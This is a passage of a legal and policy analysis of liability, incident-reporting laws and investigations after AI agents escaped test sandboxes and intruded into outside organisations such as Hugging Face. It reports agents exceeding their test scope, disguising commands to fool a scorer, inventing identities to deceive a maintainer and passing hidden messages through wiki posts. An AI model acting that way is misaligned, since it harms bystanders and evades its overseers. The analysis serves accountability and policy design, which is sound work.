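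The developer's own negligence is therefore a safer basis for a claim. A client can be liable for choosing an incompetent contractor, giving it bad instructions or controlling part of the work carelessly. Anthropic's unchecked statement about internet access and its faulty harness were its own mistakes, so the victim does not need the contractor exception to hold it responsible for either.

The contractor rule is less useful to the victim in the AISI case because AISI was not working for the developers in the way Irregular was. The victim would have to argue that the developers negligently supplied a dangerous tool to someone likely to use it unsafely, much as a car owner can be liable for lending a car to a known reckless driver. This argument is strongest against Anthropic, which already knew about the PyPI incident when AISI's test began. The same argument would have been much weaker in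 the spring.

### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. US courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain risky even when people take reasonable care. It fits poorly when a model escapes a sandbox through an open path, because reasonable care would have removed most of the danger, and better when the model escapes through an unknown flaw. Even then, the usual tests require a serious risk of physical harm, which none of the 2026 incidents is known to have caused. The case for strict liability would be much stronger if a model could plausibly disable a hospital or a power grid.

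Product liability also allows some claims without proof of negligence, but only against those who sell or otherwise distribute defective products. A research model that never leaves the developer's machines has not been distributed. The case of an unreleased model supplied to an outside evaluator is less clear, but the developer would say that it provided the model to find out whether it was safe to distribute. Whether the tested model was distributed is also in question for models that were already public when tested, because the developer had changed the configuration by removing the classifiers.

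Product liability offers little help to most bystander organisations. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, though in May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed. The EU's new product liability directive expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover its own losses.

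### UK law and claims against the government

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they make a computer perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, and know that the access is unauthorised. The intent does not have to concern a particular computer. A more serious offence covers people who recklessly impair a computer, but they too must know that their actions are unauthorised.

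AISI's staff intended the agents to carry out an authorised attack on a cyber range and did not know that Mythos 5 would try to compromise a real project, so a prosecution would almost certainly fail. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya identifies a possible gap here and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. The Act also gives victims no civil claim.

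People can, however, sue the government for negligence. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the Crown liable for its employees' wrongs in much the same way as a private employer. Public bodies are often not liable for failing to protect people from someone else, but they can be liable for harm they cause. In *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers knocked over a 76-year-old passer-by while arresting a drug dealer. The Supreme Court decided that the officers owed her a duty of care because their own actions had put her in danger.

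AISI's position is similar to that of the police in that case, since it started the test and opened the connection. The type of loss is again an obstacle to the maintainer's claim. The passer-by was physically injured, whereas the maintainer lost time, which English law would probably treat as purely economic loss.

A maintainer in the United States would also struggle to sue the British government in a US court. US courts generally hear this kind of claim against a foreign state only if the entire wrong took place in the United States. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an appeals court rejected a lawsuit by a Maryland man who said Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad.

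### Dividing a $1 million loss

The rules for sharing liability affect how much a victim can recover. In a hypothetical case, a model breaks into a company during a third-party test and causes $1 million in recoverable losses. A court assigns 40% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the evaluator and 10% to the victim for its weak security. The victim's 10% share reduces its compensation to $900,000.

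Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The developer pays $400,000 and the evaluator $500,000. If the evaluator is insolvent, the victim cannot collect that $500,000 and bears $600,000 of the loss in total.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $900,000 from either defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other, but a claim against an insolvent evaluator is worth nothing, so the developer pays the full $900,000. Some US states instead divide the evaluator's unpaid $500,000 between the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, which is 40 to 10 here, so the developer pays another $400,000 and the victim bears another $100,000.

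In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. If the evaluator has indemnified the developer in full and can pay, the evaluator bears the entire $900,000. If the clause caps the indemnity at $300,000, the developer recovers $300,000 of its $400,000 share and bears the remaining $100,000.

| Rule | Developer | Evaluator | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, everyone solvent | $400,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
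| Several liability, evaluator insolvent | $400,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several liability, evaluator insolvent | $900,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| The same, with the missing share divided | $800,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Evaluator indemnifies developer in full, everyone solvent | $0 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| The same, with a $300,000 cap | $100,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer indemnifies evaluator in full, everyone solvent | $900,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

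The indemnity does not reduce what the victim can claim. An insolvent evaluator cannot honour it, so the developer still pays $900,000 under joint and several liability.

California and England generally apply joint and several liability to economic losses of this kind when several parties cause the same harm, so a developer there has a financial reason to check that its evaluator is careful and can pay damages.

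### Contracts, insurance and safe harbours

None of the developers has published its contract with Irregular, so it is unknown whether either side agreed to indemnify the other or capped its liability. The terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models to AISI are not public either. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment. Such a requirement would help a customer, but not an outside organisation that has no such agreement.

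Developers and evaluators could solve this by promising in their contracts to pay the reasonable response costs of any outsider that a model reaches, up to a stated amount and without proof of negligence. The outsider would avoid the rule on economic loss, and the companies would know the most they could owe under the promise.

Irregular is small, so a victim's compensation may depend on the company's insurance, but there is no public information about its cover. In California, an insurer cannot cover losses that the insured causes wilfully. A victim that proves intentional hacking might therefore be unable to collect from the insurer, while a finding of negligence would leave the insurance available.

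A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or prosecute someone who follows certain rules. Under a 2022 policy, US federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research conducted in a way designed to avoid harm. A well-isolated test fits the purpose of that policy, but the policy does not prevent a victim from suing. A developer can also promise not to sue an evaluator for attacking the developer's own systems, but it cannot give permission on behalf of Hugging Face or a GitHub maintainer. No published safe-harbour term appears to cover harm to bystanders in these tests.

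### The lawsuits against OpenAI

By early December 2026, no criminal charges over the testing incidents had become public, nor had any damages claim or settlement involving a bystander organisation. Both main lawsuits concern OpenAI, and neither plaintiff was a target of the attack.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and does not seek damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

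LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law, which lets the owner of a computer sue over certain kinds of knowing access without permission and has no $5,000 threshold. Hugging Face could sue under that law directly, but LASST can't because it does not own the computers. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation's diverted staff time can count as such a loss, which makes this part of the case more plausible.

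Knowledge will be harder to prove. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the allegation that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". LASST bases its anti-hacking claim partly on OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Those decisions are good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents would enter Hugging Face.

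The requested order has a similar weakness. It would prohibit OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers, but OpenAI says it did not know about the July attack while it was happening. An order requiring specific containment measures would be easier to enforce.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming it kept such tests under strict control. This second allegation avoids much of the difficulty of proving intent, since the state can argue that OpenAI's assurances were misleading whether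 or not anyone meant the agents to hack Hugging Face.

The state also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community. It argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In 2017, a California appeals court read the doctrine broadly when it upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Lead paint was in a great many houses, though, and here the state has to show that a series of intrusions into particular systems threatens the public at large.

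Its best evidence may be the number of incidents. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these were confirmed attacks on outsiders.

The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person reached by a misleading statement as a separate violation. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models could cost it more than the penalties.

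OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak defence because, as in the tugboat case, a company can be negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice.

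Other states are investigating. Alabama issued a subpoena in August concerning consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware's justice department, which approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company in 2025, has also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, but those cases are about chatbots' conversations with the public (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

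Neither the LASST case nor California's is likely to settle what a bystander can recover, because no one in either case is seeking Hugging Face's costs. OpenAI also ran the test itself, so a court has no reason to decide when a developer is liable for an outside evaluator's actions.

### Whether the law has a gap

Lawyers disagree about how well existing law can deal with these incidents. Cohen and colleagues think it already supports a plausible claim under the CFAA. Alston & Bird is more cautious, expecting existing law to work when a user tells an agent to hack but finding the question harder when instructions are vague. The most difficult case is an agent that does something its developer and operator could not reasonably have anticipated. Even then, ignored warnings and disabled safeguards could change the analysis, so OpenAI's case is less novel than it first appears.

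Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues the opposite, that existing frameworks were not built for these questions, and notes that no one at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Above the Law also doubts that the test was criminally reckless, since removing safeguards is standard in such tests and OpenAI tried to contain its models. The article mentions a proposal by the scholars Mark Fenwick and Stefan Wrbka to give models a form of corporate personhood, with insurance funded by developers and users.

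Legal personhood for models would guarantee money to pay claims, but so would requiring developers to carry insurance, and then nobody would have to decide what it means for a model to be a defendant. Personhood could also weaken developers' incentive to build better sandboxes if they could leave the model's insurance to pay for everything. AB 316 more sensibly keeps responsibility with the companies that build and use the system.

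The legal gap is narrower than the phrase "rogue AI" suggests, because courts can hold a company responsible for a tool it used carelessly without great difficulty. The law lacks an offence of recklessly causing unauthorised access, and a reliable way for victims to recover response costs after negligent access.

Creating the offence carries more risk. Above the Law notes that prosecutors used the CFAA against Aaron Swartz, who faced 13 felony counts for bulk-downloading academic articles. A broad recklessness offence could similarly deter security researchers, whose tests can go wrong despite sensible precautions. A civil right to recover response costs would be less dangerous. It would compensate the people who had to clean up after a test and give developers and evaluators a reason to check the connection before starting one.

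## Incident reporting rules and independent investigation

A bystander organisation can claim its costs only if it knows who broke in. At least two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Hugging Face detected the attack within two days, but a week passed before it learned that OpenAI's models had carried it out.

### How long everyone took

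The dates below come mainly from accounts by Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI. Those for Meta's and Google's cases come from press reports. A dash means no date is public.

| Case | Activity began | Who discovered it | Bystander told | Other firm told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at Irregular, first three incidents | April (the earliest) | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | Irregular, 27 July | 30 July |
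| Claude at Irregular, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | – | – | 9 September |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | – | Irregular, late July | Told, – | OpenAI, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Early July | Irregular, late July | Told, – | Meta, by end of July | 5 August |
| Google's model at Irregular | May | Irregular, late July | Told, – | Google, by end of July | 18 September |
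| AISI's test | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | GitHub, before 4 August | OpenAI, 3 August | 4 August |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July | No evaluator involved | 16 July (breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |

The next table gives the delays in days. Where only the month of an event is public, the delay is a range that covers every possible date in that month. "Early July" means 1 to 10 July, and "late July" means 27 to 31 July.

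| Case | Start to discovery | Discovery to public | Start to public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, earliest of the first three | 85–114 | 6 | 91–120 |
| Claude, fourth incident | 182–242 | 9–39 | 221–251 |
| Meta | 17–30 | 5–9 | 26–35 |
| Google | 57–91 | 49–53 | 110–140 |
| AISI | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Hugging Face (discovery by OpenAI) | 9 | 1 | 10 |

In most of the Irregular cases, nearly all the delay came before anyone knew of the break-in. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the delay very little for Anthropic's victims. A duty to check for break-ins, for example by reading network logs after every test, would have helped them far more. Google is the exception, because about seven weeks of its delay came after Irregular had told it about the break-in.

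Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday and told the affected organisations the following Monday. That is quick for corporate disclosure, but the organisations' passwords had already been in an outside party's transcripts for weeks or months, and they could not have known to change them before then.

### California's definition of a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the US law most directly concerned with such events. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

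- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

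A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

The public broadcaster KQED concluded in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion. KQED reasoned that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is right for the first three categories, since nobody was hurt and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

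The fourth category is less clear. It requires no injury, and it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, a narrower exclusion than KQED described, whereas OpenAI's test measured whether models could exploit software flaws. Some agents disguised their commands to fool a scorer, which a regulator could treat as subverting OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that small experiments in cheating on a test do not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company are better evidence of such a risk, but the statute requires the risk to be linked to the deception, so the state would have to show that link.

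Outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents.

AISI's case fits the definition even less well. Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a software maintainer, but the fourth category covers only deception of the developer. A model's deception of anyone else therefore doesn't have to be reported unless someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic.

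SB 53 applies to whoever trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This excludes evaluators that have not trained such a model, including Irregular and AISI. A developer must report qualifying incidents involving its models within 15 days of discovering them, even if they happen on an evaluator's machines. Evaluators and other members of the public may also file reports voluntarily.

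### New York, Illinois and the register of auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but shortens the deadline for large frontier developers to report an incident to 72 hours. The shorter deadline will not help with an intrusion that falls outside the definition of an incident, and the duty to report still rests on the developer. Whether Illinois' SB 315 does more for bystanders will also depend on which events count and who has to report them.

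As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have allowed the state's attorney general to approve private bodies that certify AI models, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against some injury and property claims. These bodies would have had power over developers because they could withhold certification. But a certificate issued before a test could have protected a developer from claims over a sandbox that the certifier had never examined.

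AB 1405, also from 2025, came closer to regulating evaluators directly by proposing a public register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. It may still not cover a company like Irregular, since testing a model's hacking ability for a developer is different from auditing whether a system complies with a law. Registration would not have closed Irregular's network connection. The bill's main benefit to a bystander would be the channel for reporting an evaluator.

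### The EU's serious-incident duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

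The EU's code of practice sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has only the Act's general wording to follow.

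Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these tests at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Anselm Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, also reads Article 55 as applying only to providers whose models are already on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he concludes that an internal test of an unreleased model has no clear reporting channel, even though developers run their most demanding tests before release.

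The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

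The Commission's reading makes sense for bystanders, who suffer the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. Küsters's reading fits the text better, at least for OpenAI's research model, because the exemption depends on when a model reaches the market and doesn't mention where it has effects. His argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI described only the research model as pre-release. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code's reporting commitments cover a model's whole lifecycle, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

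OpenAI's first known incident report concerned its agents' takeover of a dormant German-language wiki. Over about two months, the agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when.

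### Who is left out

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Does it reach a third-party evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | State emergency office, or another authority if lives are at risk | No, but anyone may report |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | The state | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | AI Office | No |
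| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | AI Office | No |

Leaving evaluators out of reporting rules matters because they often learn of an incident first, as Irregular did in three of the cases and AISI did in its own. Under such rules, a developer's deadline begins only when its evaluator decides to tell it about the incident. Legislators could require evaluators to notify both the developer and the authority, perhaps with a short first notice and a fuller one later. That would add paperwork for small companies and non-profits, but a first notice can be limited to the date, the model and the address it reached.

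None of these rules requires anyone to tell the bystander organisation about the attack. Data-protection law does not solve this problem either. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that loses personal data generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the loss to notify its regulator. That duty falls on the organisation that the model attacked, which may not know about the attack. Telling that organisation promptly would protect its customers sooner than telling a state office would.

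### The official inquiries

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face but while Google was still silent. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It can fine a company for a misleading answer, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

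In October the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and on 6 November it sent them more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. Newsit, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. For now the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

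The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards. It also plans to subpoena third parties, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. If Irregular is among them, the FTC could obtain the setup documents and network records that might show what Irregular promised its customers. The FTC had not announced a result by early December.

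Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September with 16 questions. He called the decision to continue testing "reckless" and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He also asked for every earlier case in which OpenAI's agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. The answers were due on 1 October, and the subcommittee does not appear to have published any findings. Members of the House of Representatives had earlier asked for OpenAI's internal incident logs by 24 August, but received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

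The White House may produce its own reporting rule. On 4 October, President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton wants a timely reporting process and is considering making it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The group has since called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the group did not mention how it would check compliance or punish companies that don't report.

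Clayton said of AI products that break into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." This would give every bystander an identifiable company to approach, even when an evaluator had left the connection open. As a reporting rule, it has the same weakness as the state laws, because that company may be the last to find out about a break-in.

### Who checks the companies' accounts

Official inquiries can compel answers, but they are slow and rarely have staff who can analyse thousands of transcripts. Technical investigators have so far worked at a company's invitation. METR wants independent root-cause investigations instead, but OpenAI chose the investigators for METR's own review there, gave them free use of its models rather than a fee, and could redact their report.

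The research model that the investigators could not question accounted for 95% of the agents' attack activity, according to Hawley's letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Mother Jones quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House, as objecting that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". His complaint about the terms is fair, but it does little to discredit the investigators, who published those limits themselves.

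Anthropic has also engaged METR, and AISI said it intended to. If all three reviews go ahead, one non-profit will have examined most of the major incidents and could compare them, which no company can do alone. But METR's own work includes evaluating models, and it depends on developers for access, so it has an interest in what the rules for evaluators will be. A second investigator with different funding would make METR's conclusions easier to trust.

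In September 2026, Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI said it would do the same, and in November it announced an arrangement with four outside groups. An embedded evaluator could have seen the forbidden internet access at OpenAI in May, instead of reading about it in August. But if its contract made everything it saw confidential, it could not have warned anyone outside the company. The agreement would need to let the evaluator warn a bystander or an authority without the company's permission, and protect it from losing access for doing so.

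An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, while one that takes no money from developers may have too few staff to follow the work. If each developer paid into a shared fund and an independent board chose the evaluators, an evaluator would be less likely to lose a contract for criticizing a developer.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and Trump's description of it as "morally binding" gives no one a right to enforce it. Nothing in it would let a bystander demand an audit after an intrusion. Financial auditing offers some guidance on how to make the external auditor independent. Companies in the United States choose and pay their auditors, but after the Enron scandal Congress gave the choice to a board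 committee instead of the managers, and created a public body to inspect the auditors' work. The accord's board committee could likewise choose the external auditor.

Küsters proposes independent accident investigation for AI, as in aviation, where investigators examine crashes of test flights as well as certified aircraft. In the United States, Congress funds the National Transportation Safety Board, which decides what to investigate and publishes its findings. Manufacturers contribute technical knowledge but do not control the report. A similar board for AI could have asked who at OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, who at AISI approved the open connection, and what Irregular had told its customers. No invited reviewer has yet published answers to all three questions.

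An AI board would need access to unreleased models and would have to withhold some details of attacks. SB 53 already requires developers that remove information from other published documents to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. Extending this sensible rule to incident reports would let a board or a court check later whether a company had removed information to protect security or to avoid embarrassment.

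### Blameless reporting and penalties

The argument for blameless reporting is that people hide mistakes when they are punished for disclosing them, and other organisations then repeat those mistakes. In July, OpenAI's disclosure prompted the searches that uncovered the break-ins at Irregular. If OpenAI had said nothing, Irregular's connection might have stayed open for months longer.

Recent enforcement could discourage future disclosures. The European Commission's specific questions and the FTC's first demands went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had disclosed the most. Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper had found them, and has faced less public pressure. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they would face less scrutiny if they stayed silent.

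Voluntary disclosure also has limits, as OpenAI's incomplete first statement and Google's silence showed. A blameless postmortem protects a company's staff, but it was never meant to release the company from its obligations to outsiders, who had no say in the risks.

The less likely a concealed incident is to come out, the larger the fine for concealment must be to make disclosure worthwhile. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company *C* in investigations and lost business. If the company conceals it, the incident comes out anyway with probability *p*, and the company then pays *C* plus a fine *F*. Concealment therefore costs *p* × (*C* + *F*) on average, which is cheaper than disclosure whenever *F* is less than *C* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. If *C* is $20 million and the chance of exposure is 50%, the fine must exceed $20 million to make disclosure cheaper. If the chance is 10%, it must exceed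 $180 million.

SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation would tip that balance only if the company thought it was about 95% likely to be exposed. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is more likely to matter, because it would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Either fine works only if the law covers the incident.

Protecting those who report lowers *C*, which reduces the fine needed under the same formula. Raising *p* through monitoring or embedded evaluators also reduces it. American aviation combines these measures. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

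Under a comparable rule for AI tests, a developer or evaluator could avoid a regulator's fine by reporting an unintended containment failure within a few days, telling the organisation affected and preserving its own records. The rule would probably protect Irregular for overlooking a company name. It would not protect Google for its seven weeks of public silence, or anyone who continued a test after the agents had visibly left its scope. The protection should apply only to regulatory fines, so any claim Hugging Face may have for its costs should not depend on how quickly OpenAI disclosed its role.
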